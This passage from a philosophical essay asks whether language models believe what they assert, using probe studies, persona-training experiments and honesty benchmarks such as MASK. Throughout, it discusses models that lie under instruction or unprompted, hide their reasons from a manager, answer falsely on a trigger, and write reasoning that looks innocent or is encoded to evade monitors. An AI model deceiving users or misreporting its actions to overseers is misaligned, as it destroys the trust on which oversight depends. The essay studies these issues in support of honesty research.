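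Training had a different effect on models that learned to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average truth ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues remark that such models behave as though they believe the false answers.

A high defence rating isn't a commitment in Singh's or Bilgrami's sense. A student in a debating competition may think she could defend her side very firmly and still not be committed to it. The rating is closer to Brandom's kind of commitment, because a speaker who is committed in his sense has to defend what she says. But being able to defend a claim is different from being answerable for it, and Asad and colleagues stress that the ratings don't show whether a model would keep to its answer. Researchers could find out by testing the same answers in the kind of conversation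 that Sokol and colleagues used.

The truth rating raises a further problem for the assertion view, because the rating is also something the model says. A model that gives an answer and then rates it 0.05 has come close to saying, "This is so, but it almost certainly isn't." If a model's assertions settle what it believes, we need to know which of the two it meant sincerely. The rating is the better candidate when the researchers have told the model to answer falsely, but when there was no such instruction, we can't tell from the words alone. In such cases, Asad and colleagues identified the deceptive answers by having another model compare each answer with the facts and with the reasoning that led to it.

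## Whether a contrary internal state is a belief or only information

Even if the model does commit itself to its "yes" about the bridge, we still don't know whether the pattern behind the probe's 0.1 is a belief or only information. The shop owner's contrary state looked like a belief because it affected her lease and the advice she gave her daughter. To test the exclusion claim, we need to know whether an internal state could affect a model's behavior in a similar way.

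### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose their four criteria in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look inside models because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs work badly on models. An economist can find out how likely someone thinks it is to rain by paying them more for a more accurate forecast, but a model can't collect the money and may not care about it. However, researchers can read and alter every number in a model. Herrmann and Levinstein think a state can meet each criterion by degrees, and that the better a state meets the criteria, the more useful it is to treat that state as a belief.

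A representation is accurate if it is mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. In the bridge example, the probe did well on its test statements, but that result depends on which statements the researchers chose. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. Because accuracy is about how often a representation is right overall, the pattern behind the 0.1 could be accurate and still be wrong about the bridge.

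Coherence requires the scores to fit together. If the claim that the bridge opened before 1900 scores 0.1, its negation should score about 0.9, and the claim that it opened before 1850 should score no more than 0.1. Rewording a claim shouldn't change its score. Some recent probes do fairly well on such tests. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a probe to one model's responses to statements about cities and translations, then applied it unchanged to 15 models. The probe still separated true statements from false ones after fine-tuning, and negating a claim moved the score in the expected direction for all 12 testable targets. But coherence isn't enough for belief, because a pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe might be just as coherent.

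Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation works across subjects, so a probe that works for bridges should also work for plants and sums. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this. The pattern that separated true from false differed even between statements about cities and their negations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent patterns only in more capable models. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since it makes a representation easier for us to read. A model that kept track of bridges and plants in different ways could still have beliefs about both.

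The last criterion, use, requires the model to use the representation as it would use a belief when it works out what to write. Researchers can test this by altering the representation. Suppose a user wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75, and the model recommends the $50 one. The researchers then shift its representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

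The model's "yes" about the bridge is some evidence that it doesn't use the pattern marking the claim as false, since a model that relied on that pattern would presumably say "no". But the pattern could still affect other answers, as it might in the model that says the bridge opened before 1900 but is "just over a hundred years old". A score of 0.1 doesn't show whether it does, so researchers would have to alter the pattern and see whether the stated age changed.

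### Why use separates belief from information

A computer with an encyclopedia on its disk could meet the first three criteria. The articles are mostly accurate, they rarely contradict one another, and the same program can look up facts on any subject. But the computer doesn't believe the articles, because their content doesn't affect how it runs. The same is true of the librarian and the local history she hasn't read.

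A good probe can extract information that the model never computed. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Probes could identify from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But in principle a powerful probe could have recovered the moves from the activations and computed the position from them. The researchers therefore altered the activations that seemed to represent the board, and the model began to predict moves that suited the altered position, which showed that it was using the representation.

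Other states are easy to read from a model's activations but harder to use to control its answers. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a model simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers was even, and told it to write several lines before its verdict. At each point they calculated which verdict the model's probabilities favoured. On average, this preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, and they could read it from the model's activations. But altering the activations to shift the preference didn't reliably change the answer the model wrote.

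To be a belief, a state must also affect behaviour in the right way. The subdoxastic state that registers shifted dots affects what people report, but it isn't a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it is hard to test whether a model uses a representation as a belief, because a belief's effects depend on the believer's goals. A model trying to inform someone and one trying to deceive them would both do better with true beliefs, but would write different things.

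If the pattern behind the 0.1 did meet all four criteria, Bilgrami and Coliva could call it a belief in the dispositional sense. On Brandom's view, users could treat the model as committed to the contrary claim once the pattern showed in the model's behavior. Singh would still ask whether the model itself held the representation to the standard of truth, which the four criteria don't settle.

A stricter commitment theorist could object that the criteria assume a model's beliefs would be internal representations. Herrmann and Levinstein make this assumption for practical reasons and acknowledge that many theories of belief don't require it. So the theorist can consistently deny that the pattern is a belief. But she can't reasonably call it *only* information, like the facts in an unread book, because it would be guiding the model's answers on other subjects. She would need a third category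 for it, as she would for the state that sends a dog behind the sofa after its ball.

### Representing the world without believing anything

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. A model's internal states carry information about the world and help cause its behaviour. They support recognisable reasoning and can mirror the structure of what they represent. Finally, training selected them because they were useful for prediction, much as natural selection shaped the states of animals.

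For example, researchers found patterns in the Llama-2 models that encode where places are and when events happened. These differ from the pattern a truth probe is meant to detect. A model could represent the bridge as opening in 1904 without representing the sentence "The bridge opened before 1900" as false. If the model used that date to work out the bridge's age, its representation of the date would be a better candidate for a contrary belief than the probe's output of 0.1.

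Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs. They say nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they think the evidence about these is inconclusive. Models that write software can make a plan and follow it through many steps, which looks like the behaviour of something with beliefs and goals. But a user sets the model's goals, the model usually starts each session afresh, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can change what it does.

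Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about this instability. One reply they consider is that each session involves a different believer. Another is that a model's answers vary because what it says sometimes differs from what it believes. The second reply is inconsistent with the assertion view when the answers are given in earnest.

Their argument therefore helps the exclusion claim in one way, because it allows for internal states that represent the world without being beliefs. But on their account, such a state might not be a belief because it lacks a stable connection to action. They don't suggest that the model would have to avow the state for it to be a belief.

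### What models will defend in character

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model that speaks as a historical figure also comes to represent that figure's mistakes as true. The 15 personas were ten real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they generated 120 statements in each of several categories. One category contained false claims that the persona would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Another contained claims on similar topics that were also false but that the persona would have rejected.

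The researchers gave the models these personas in several ways. The simplest was to describe the character in the instructions. In ordinary persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 questions answered in character. In deeper character training, they started from a short account of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer replies that fitted this account, and then trained it on reflections in which the character described itself. For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model's answers worse on many unrelated subjects.

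They then compared the models' internal states with their behaviour. They fitted a truth probe to 800 true and 800 false statements, refitting it for each model whose weights they had changed, and rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. To test behaviour, they inserted a false claim into a conversation as if the model had just made it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the tested model stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

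The main results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Movement of false claims towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that produced broad misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

These figures are not perfectly comparable. The +0.28 covers only claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them, whereas the 56 per cent covers 390 claims of 13 kinds, some of them harmless. At one layer of the network, the persona's false beliefs moved further than the matched false claims by +0.124. At a later layer, the difference was +0.201.

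After ordinary fine-tuning, the models identified themselves as the persona in 98.4 per cent of their answers to questions about who they were. But the persona's false beliefs still had an average probe score of only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the persona would have accepted. When challenged, the models often withdrew a false belief while staying in character. They defended true claims from the period 64.9 per cent of the time, so they weren't simply giving way to any challenge.

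This isn't a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, because a model told to speak as Darwin isn't answering in earnest, and so the assertion view doesn't imply that it believes in the aether. The study is more useful for the exclusion claim, because it shows whether an internal score is related to what a model does. After ordinary persona fine-tuning, the models defended roughly 7 per cent of the claims whose scores were one standard deviation below the average, and 27 per cent of those one standard deviation above it. The relationship was weak, with an average correlation of 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas. This suggests that the probe detects something relevant to the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects, because something else, such as how often a claim appears in old books, could affect both the score and the behaviour.

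The challenge test is also a poor measure of commitment, because the researchers attributed claims to the model that it had not made itself. If a colleague sent a letter in a woman's name and she withdrew it as soon as someone questioned it, we would learn little about whether she stands by her own claims. To learn whether models stand by theirs, the researchers would have had to challenge claims the models had made themselves.

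The study's most interesting result for the exclusion claim is that a model's defence of a claim did not always match its internal representation of that claim. Character training led the model to defend its false claims at least as often as the training that produced misalignment did, but it moved the claims' probe scores less, even at the later layer. The misaligned models also defended ordinary factual falsehoods at high rates, although in Llama the average probe score of these falsehoods had moved by only 0.01.

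The results fit two descriptions of those models. If defending a claim shows commitment, and commitment is belief, the models believed ordinary falsehoods that the probe still classed as false. If the probe shows what a model believes, they defended claims they didn't believe. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for the two kinds of measurement together, so they don't have to choose between them.

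The probe scores may not measure belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, and old scientific errors can sound more plausible than ordinary falsehoods. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* makes a similar concession, noting that models learn largely by imitating human text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) avoids part of this problem by defining a model's "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. But this definition comes close to assuming the sufficiency claim. The researchers also discarded every question that the assistant answered wrongly, so their test doesn't cover cases where a model sincerely gives a false answer and a probe score contradicts it.

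### What a stated probability is evidence of

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested without probes whether one number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's responses to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model decided whether a patient should be tested for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players hide their roles, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

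They asked 16 questions about each case. One asked for a probability, two asked the model to choose among five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to order the test or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single degree of belief, z, lay behind all the answers to a case. For each decision, they related z to the probability P that the model would say yes:

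logit(P) = a + b × logit(z)

Here logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x / (1 − x), and a and b are numbers fitted to the model's answers to that question. Because b must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely.

Suppose the instructions are to order the test if the chance of disease is above 20 per cent. A model that follows them should be equally likely to order the test or not when z is 0.2. If b is 4, this makes a about 5.55. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.90 that the model will order the test when z is 0.3, and about 0.04 when z is 0.1.

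Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. They measured success by concordance, the proportion of compared pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

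They also estimated z from the stated probability alone. For the best models, this kept over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance achieved by using all the other answers. So if a capable model says that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of kidney disease, we have good reason to expect it to decide much as someone who believed that would. If it said that the bridge probably opened before 1900, that would also be good evidence of what it would do, and probably better evidence than a probe score that nobody had connected with its decisions.

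This supports trusting a model's answers as evidence of its beliefs, but evidence of a belief need not be the belief itself. Weaker models' stated probabilities predicted the rest of their behaviour less well. It makes sense to say that those models reported their degrees of belief inaccurately. If a model's degree of belief were simply the probability it stated, the report could never be inaccurate, and we would have to attribute every mismatch between its stated probability and its behaviour to its decisions.

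Smolin and Wilder treated the stated probability as one imperfect measurement of z, so a defender of the assertion view could object that they assumed this from the start. But they could also predict in the other direction, estimating z from a capable model's decisions and using it to predict the probability the model would state when asked. If the statement created the belief, it would be surprising that the model's separate decisions already revealed so much about that belief.

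She could reply that the belief is the model's standing disposition to give that answer, which it has before it answers. This is a better view, and it fits the version of the assertion view that requires stable assent. But she would then have to explain why only the disposition to speak counts as the belief, since the same z predicts what the model is disposed to decide. The results fit Schwitzgebel's view, on which the whole pattern of dispositions matters, at least as well.

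Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state, and they say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. They also found that the probabilities a model stated depended partly on what it had written first. When two of the models reasoned about the same case several times, about half of the variation in their stated probabilities came from differences in that reasoning. A stated probability is therefore better evidence about the conversation in which the model gives it than about the model in general.

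Language models seem to be less reliable when they explain their choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A simple statistical model of their earlier choices predicted new ones about 80 per cent of the time. But the attribute that a language model named as most important matched the one that best explained its choice only about 61 per cent of the time. The statistical model may not have identified the real reason in every case, and people also misreport why they choose things. Still, commitment theorists expect believers to be able to give their reasons, so the mismatch is a reason not to rely on everything a language model says about itself.

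### An experiment that would favour one side

None of these studies tested whether a model's other choices were guided by an answer it had given in earnest or by an internal state that contradicted that answer. Such a test could provide evidence for or against the exclusion claim.

The researchers would first look for questions that a model answered consistently, in its own words and however the question was worded, while a truth probe gave the opposite result. They would use only a probe that had already done well on accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Such questions probably exist, since Orgad and colleagues, whom Tran cites, found that a model may encode the correct answer while producing a wrong one.

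Next, in separate conversations, they would give the model decisions that depend on the same fact without asking about it directly. In the bridge example, they could let it search for a report of the opening in only one of two newspaper archives, one ending in 1899 and the other beginning in 1900. They could also offer it a bet that pays £1 if the bridge opened before 1900 and costs £3 if it didn't. The bet is worth (0.9 × £1) − (0.1 × £3), or 60p, on average if the model's degree of belief that the bridge opened before 1900 is 0.9, but it loses £2.60 on average if that degree is 0.1. The researchers should run the test with and without written reasoning, because a model that first writes that the bridge opened before 1900 will probably choose accordingly.

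They would then alter the internal pattern so that it marked the claim as true, and repeat the decisions. As a control, they would make changes of the same size in random directions, in case any interference disrupted the model's choices. Tran describes a result by Kumaran that suggests such an intervention can work. In Gemma models, altering activations along a direction connected with stated confidence changed how often a model declined to give its answer to a user.

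If the model chose the older archive and accepted the bet both before and after the change, the pattern would seem to make no difference to these decisions, and the exclusion claim would probably be right about it. Suppose instead that the model chose the newer archive and refused the bet before the change, then reversed both choices afterward, while answering "yes" throughout. The pattern would then be guiding the model's choices much as the shop owner's hidden belief guides hers.

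The researchers could strengthen the second result by showing the model good evidence that the bridge opened in 1895. If the probe's score rose and the model's choices changed without any interference, the state would be responding to evidence as well as guiding decisions. A strict commitment theorist could still refuse to call it a belief because the model had never committed itself to the contrary claim. But she would have to defend that definition without claiming that the state was only information.

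The result might also be mixed. The pattern might affect which archive the model chose but not whether it accepted the bet, or affect its choices only when it didn't write out its reasoning. Then neither the answer nor the internal state would settle what the model believed, and Schwitzgebel's verdict that the question has no plain yes-or-no answer would be more convincing.

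## What becomes of lying and honesty if assertion settles belief

A landlord who tells his tenant that an engineer inspected the boiler is lying if he believes that nobody did. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition, under which lying is stating something one believes to be false, intending someone else to accept it as true. Lying therefore requires a conflict between what one asserts and what one believes, which a model can't have if its assertions settle its beliefs.

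### Why no model could lie

Suppose for now that the assertion view covers every assertion, whether or not the model is answering in earnest. The argument is then short:

1. A model lies only if it asserts something that it believes to be false.
2. If a model asserts p, it believes p.
3. If a model asserts p, no contrary state inside it is a belief.
4. So a model that asserts p doesn't believe that p is false.
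5. So no model lies.

The argument depends on step 3, the exclusion claim. With step 2 alone, a model could believe p because it had asserted p and also believe that p was false, so it could still assert something it believed to be false.

In the original bridge example, this conclusion is not a problem, because nobody has asked the model to mislead anyone. If the bridge opened in 1904, most people would say that the model was wrong or failed to use information it had, but they wouldn't call it a liar.

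Now suppose that the owner of a Victorian pier sets up the same model as a guide for tourists and instructs it to mislead them about the age of the bridge, so that they will visit his pier instead. A tourist asks whether the bridge opened before 1900, and this time the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and prints "no". According to the argument, the owner's instruction has made the model believe that the bridge did not open before 1900, so the model has told the tourist what it believes and has not lied.

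The assertion view gives an equally odd result for bluffing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes deception that works by appearance or reflex, such as a stick insect's camouflage, from deception that depends on what the deceiver expects others to think, such as a poker player's bluff. Suppose a model with a poor hand raises the stakes. It has asserted nothing, so on the assertion view it can still believe its hand is poor, and so can bluff. But if it adds "I have two aces", the view implies that it now believes it has two aces.

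Companies also publish figures for how often their models lie, which would all be zero if no model could lie. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines lying as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true". According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a 50 per cent threshold for a model's rate of dishonesty and then released a coding model with a rate of 71.9 per cent. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

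Brandom could account for the lying landlord only by considering how the landlord reasons as well as what he says. A defender of the assertion view also has to account for lying models, and she can try to do this in at least four ways.

### Counting only sincere assertions

She can point out that the assertion view has always covered only sincere assertions. The pier owner's model isn't answering sincerely, so its "no" doesn't show what it believes, and step 2 doesn't apply.

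This is the natural reply, but it needs an account of sincerity that doesn't already depend on belief. Singh can't provide one, because on his view a speaker sincerely asserts p only if she is committed to the truth of p, and whether she has that commitment is what we are trying to find out. Answering in earnest looked more promising, but it requires the speaker to have no wish to mislead.

The trouble with that condition is that whether a speaker wishes to mislead depends on what the speaker takes to be true, which is what the speaker believes. Suppose an engineer did inspect the boiler last month, while the landlord was away, and left no note. What the landlord tells his tenant is then true, but he still wishes to mislead the tenant, because he takes it to be false.

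The defender could instead define earnestness by circumstances, so that a model answers in earnest unless someone has told it to play a part, recite a text or mislead. This definition isn't circular, anyone who can see the instructions can apply it, and it classifies the pier owner's model correctly. But in the tests by Asad and colleagues, two models sometimes misled users without being told to. Those answers would count as earnest under this definition, so the defender would have to say that the models believed them.

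She could also look at how the model arrives at its answer. The model would be in earnest if its answer came from whatever information it has about the bridge, and not from some other goal. This seems closer to what we mean by sincerity. But to apply this test, researchers would have to find out what information the model has and whether the answer came from it. A contrary internal state would then help decide whether the answer was sincere, and so whether it settled what the model believes.

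Even a good definition would only remove an obstacle to calling the "no" a lie. For it to be a lie, the model must also believe that the bridge opened before 1900. It hasn't said so to the tourist, so she still needs to explain where that belief comes from.

### Counting stable answers to neutral questions

A defender of the assertion view could say that a model believes what it would answer if nobody were pressuring it. This version of the view requires stable assent, and it is close to how MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures lying. In the MASK paper, Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when it is under no direct pressure to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. They leave open whether models believe things in the way people do.

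Each test concerns a claim whose truth the researchers know. They first ask the model about the claim in a setting that gives it a reason to answer falsely, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. Then, in separate conversations, they ask a neutral question about the claim three times. If the claim is yes-or-no and the three answers agree, they ask two related questions to check whether the model's answers are consistent. Another model reads all the replies and records what each implies about the claim, and a program compares the results.

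Applied to the bridge, the method would work like this:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes, and the related answers fit | "It opened after 1900" | Lie |
| Yes, yes, yes, and the related answers fit | "Accounts of the date differ" | Evasion |
| Yes, yes, yes, and the related answers fit | "It opened before 1900" | Honest, even if the bridge opened in 1904 |
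| Yes, no, yes | "It opened after 1900" | No belief, so no lie |

A model's honesty score is the share of examples in which it doesn't lie. Evasions and missing beliefs therefore raise the score. If a model lies in 20 of 100 examples and evades or lacks a belief in 30, it scores 80 per cent, although it lies in 20 of the 70 examples where it has a clear belief and gives a clear answer.

When Ren and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025, they listed lying rates for ten well-known models, ranging from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. By October 2026, honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, ranged from about 42 to 96 per cent, so the best model lied in about 4 per cent of the examples. Scale Labs adds that evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of a model's results.

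Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but lied more often. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models. Most still fitted that pattern, but two were clearly more honest than expected.

This method gives sensible results for both versions of the bridge example. The model says "yes" whenever someone asks it neutrally, so its original answer was honest and the "no" it gave the tourist was a lie. But other conversations, rather than the tourist's, now settle what the model believes. If Chalmers is right that each conversation involves a different speaker, the speaker who said "no" to the tourist never said "yes" to anyone.

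MASK also relies on more than assertions. In 27 per cent of the leaderboard's examples, the instructions state the relevant fact and encourage the model to give the user a false story. The researchers ask no neutral question in these cases, because they assume that the model believes what the instructions state. That assumption is reasonable, but a defender of the assertion view can't make it, because the model hasn't asserted the fact to anyone.

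The method also misses some deceit. In an example that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model working for a church knows that there are rodents in the building, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any. The model admits that they do, but falsely adds that the rodents stay well away from the areas people use. By MASK's procedure this isn't a lie, because the model told the truth about the one claim being tested. More seriously, a model that has learned always to conceal something might give the same false answer to neutral questions as it gives under pressure. The benchmark would then record the false answer as the model's belief and score the model as honest.

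### Whether a prompt changes what a model believes

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda raise a different problem for this method. If a model answers "yes" in one conversation and "no" in another, it may have lied in one of them, or the second prompt may have changed its belief.

The researchers tested this by telling Google's Gemini, in its instructions, that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then asking it to stop role-playing and describe itself. Gemini gave up the claim to be Qwen only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts designed to break through its instructions. When the instructions told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the simple request made it identify itself as Gemini. The request also almost always worked with instructions from MASK, which casts the model in parts such as a secret service agent.

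Smith and colleagues conclude that the instructions had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so it wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen. If they are right, a test that compares this statement with Gemini's usual answer would wrongly classify it as a lie. They considered whether Gemini was only obeying its instructions, and rejected this because Gemini gave up a pretence so easily. That doesn't seem decisive. A model merely obeying "You are Qwen" might also ignore a request to stop role-playing, since nobody had told it that it was playing a role. A better sign of belief is that good evidence could change Gemini's answer.

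The secret service example suggests that a model may also be writing fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that there had been a security breach. When the president asked the agent whether the documents were safe, the model assured him that they were, but it also described the agent's posture and the steadiness of his voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed it was really guarding anything. The pier owner's model could likewise have lied to the tourist, changed its mind about the bridge, or played the part of a dishonest guide.

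The assertion view handles the Qwen case well, since a model that says in earnest that it is Qwen believes that it is. But Smith and colleagues reach their conclusion from a functional view of belief, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. They adopt this view partly because it is more permissive than one that requires a stored representation of each belief. A chess program that chooses each move by a fresh search may often make a certain kind of attack without containing any representation of it. Similarly, they think a belief could be real without being stored anywhere in particular.

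They also think this way of talking works. A programmer who says that Gemini "thinks" he is using one software tool when he is using another knows what to add to his next prompt. We also have to mention beliefs to describe the kind of deception they worry about most. For example, we say that a model knows it is in training, wants a certain outcome and therefore decides to behave well for now.

On this view, the "no" to the tourist is only one piece of evidence. We usually work out what an animal believes by assuming we know what it wants. If a hungry dog runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. But we know much less about what language models want, if they want anything. A chatbot also does little except talk, so when it contradicts itself, it has no other behavior that could show which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore hope to learn more from models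 that act, for example by writing and running software.

### Counting what the model concludes in its reasoning

A defender of the assertion view could also point to the reasoning many models write before they answer. Singh counts beliefs we assert only "in our heads" as avowed, and written reasoning could be the model's version of these. Suppose the pier owner's model writes, "The bridge opened in the 1890s, but I have been told to mislead visitors, so I'll say it is newer", and then tells the tourist that it opened after 1900. The model has lied, because it asserted the opposite of what it avowed in its reasoning.

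This repair is the most attractive, because belief still depends on what the model avows. It also gives sincerity a clear meaning, since an answer is sincere when it matches the conclusion the model reached in its reasoning. It suits Singh's kind of commitment better than Brandom's, because the tourist never sees the reasoning and can't hold the model to it.

An immediate problem with this account is that it implies a model can't lie if it answers without written reasoning, as the model in the bridge example did when it printed a single word. The pier owner's model would mislead tourists just as well with its reasoning switched off, but on this account it would no longer be lying.

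The defender also has to explain why a model's reasoning counts for more than its answer in determining what it believes. When a person silently concludes that something is true, she normally has no audience to mislead. But developers may monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. A model could learn to write reasoning that looks innocent to them, and we would then need to know whether the reasoning was sincere.

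Smith and colleagues cite work by Arcuschin and others, which found that in ordinary use a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its answer. Smith and colleagues think that when a model plainly writes that it intends to deceive, researchers can usually take this as proof that it does. The absence of such a statement proves much less. If researchers relied on written reasoning alone, they would class every deception that a model didn't write down as honest.

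Currently, models do badly at complicated tasks when they can't write out their reasoning, and all of the most sophisticated deceptions that Smith and colleagues know of involved written reasoning. They add that this may be misleading, since researchers may be unable to recognise sophisticated deceptions that happen without it. They also expect the evidence to get weaker, because future models may reason more within a single step, write their reasoning in a code that monitors can't read, or reason in activations instead of words.

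A commitment theorist can accept that unfaithful reasoning need not be insincere. Someone who avows a claim is saying that it is true, not explaining what caused their behaviour, and people often avow things sincerely while misunderstanding their own motives. But if a model writes in its reasoning that a bridge opened in the 1890s and then answers every later question as if it had opened in the 1920s, it would be hard to say that merely writing the earlier date committed the model to it.

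### Replacing lying with a duty to disclose

The defender could instead accept that models can't lie and hold them to a different standard. If a receptionist tells a patient that her test was normal when the clinic's files show it was abnormal, the clinic has failed her, even if the receptionist hasn't seen the result and isn't lying. We could likewise require a model to disclose relevant information it carries, whatever it believes. By this standard, the pier owner's model is at fault if it could have used the information it carried about the bridge to give the tourist a better answer.

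A duty to disclose avoids the puzzles about sincerity, and it covers the case of the church's rodents, which the definition of lying handled badly. But a model contains too much information to disclose all of it, and it should keep some of it private, such as the account details a bank's chatbot can see. The duty would also have to be limited to information the model can actually use. Otherwise, a model would be at fault whenever a clever enough probe could extract something the model had no way of reporting.

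The new standard also blurs the distinction, which people care about, between overlooking information and setting out to mislead. In the original example, the model may have overlooked information that pointed to a later date, whereas the pier owner's model set out to mislead. Both failed to disclose something, but the second failure seems worse, and we would expect that model to mislead people again. And when a model invents a statistic, it may have no better figure to disclose.

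The hardest case is one in which the model's information is wrong. Suppose the bridge opened in 1895, but the model represents it as opening in 1904 and uses that date in all its reasoning about the bridge. A hotel beside the bridge instructs the model to make the bridge sound older than it is, so it tells the guidebook writer that the bridge opened before 1900. This is true, and the model has no true information to the contrary, but it has still tried to mislead her. To fault it, we have to say that it should have told her what it took to be true. What it took to be true is then a state that can be mistaken and that the model uses in deciding what to say, which makes it very like a belief.

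Disclosure works better as an addition to a rule against lying than as a replacement for it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets out how it wants them to behave. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, one kind of honesty that Anthropic assesses under the constitution is truthfulness, which means asserting only what the model believes to be true. If assertion always settled belief, Claude couldn't break this rule. Anthropic also assesses whether Claude expresses the right amount of uncertainty and avoids creating false impressions through framing, omission or technically true statements. Those requirements would still have some force, but they were meant to accompany the truthfulness rule.

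### What a model knows but does not say

Some researchers try to find out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. Smith and colleagues mention that other researchers trained models to believe that the user was of a particular gender but not to reveal this directly. The supposed gender still affected how the models behaved. Suppose such a model tells a user in earnest that it has no idea whether she is a woman, and then recommends women's shoes. On the assertion view, the model carries the information that she is a woman but doesn't believe it.

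Researchers could still look for the information by asking indirect questions, comparing the recommendations the model gives different users, or reading and altering its activations. Only their description of success would change. If they eventually got the model to say "You are a woman", we would ordinarily say it had admitted what it believed all along. On the assertion view, it would have formed the belief when it said so.

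Admissions of lying are harder to redescribe. After GPT-4o replied to prompts on MASK, Ren and colleagues asked it whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. If every assertion settled belief, GPT-4o would believe it had lied whenever it admitted to lying, and that belief would always be false.

When a model doesn't use the information it has, critics would be unfair to say that the assertion view only relabels a hidden belief as information. If the date 1904 can be read from a model's activations but has no effect on what it does, calling the date a hidden belief suggests that the model is concealing it. Its developers might then try to make the model more honest, when they need to get it to use the date.

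The charge is much stronger when the information guides what the model does. A company might use a model to buy its supplies. The model tells its manager that a supplier is financially sound, but one of its internal states marks the supplier as close to bankruptcy. That state leads the model to move orders elsewhere, ask for refunds and leave the reasons out of its reports. To predict what the model will do next, the manager needs to know what it takes to be true about the supplier and what it is trying to achieve. If she calls the state information, she has to add that it combines with the model's aims, guides its choices and may be mistaken.

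A defender of the commitment theory can answer that the model has committed itself to the claim that the supplier is sound, and never to the claim that it isn't. That matters if the manager wants to hold someone to the statement, but it doesn't help her decide whether to let the model place another order.
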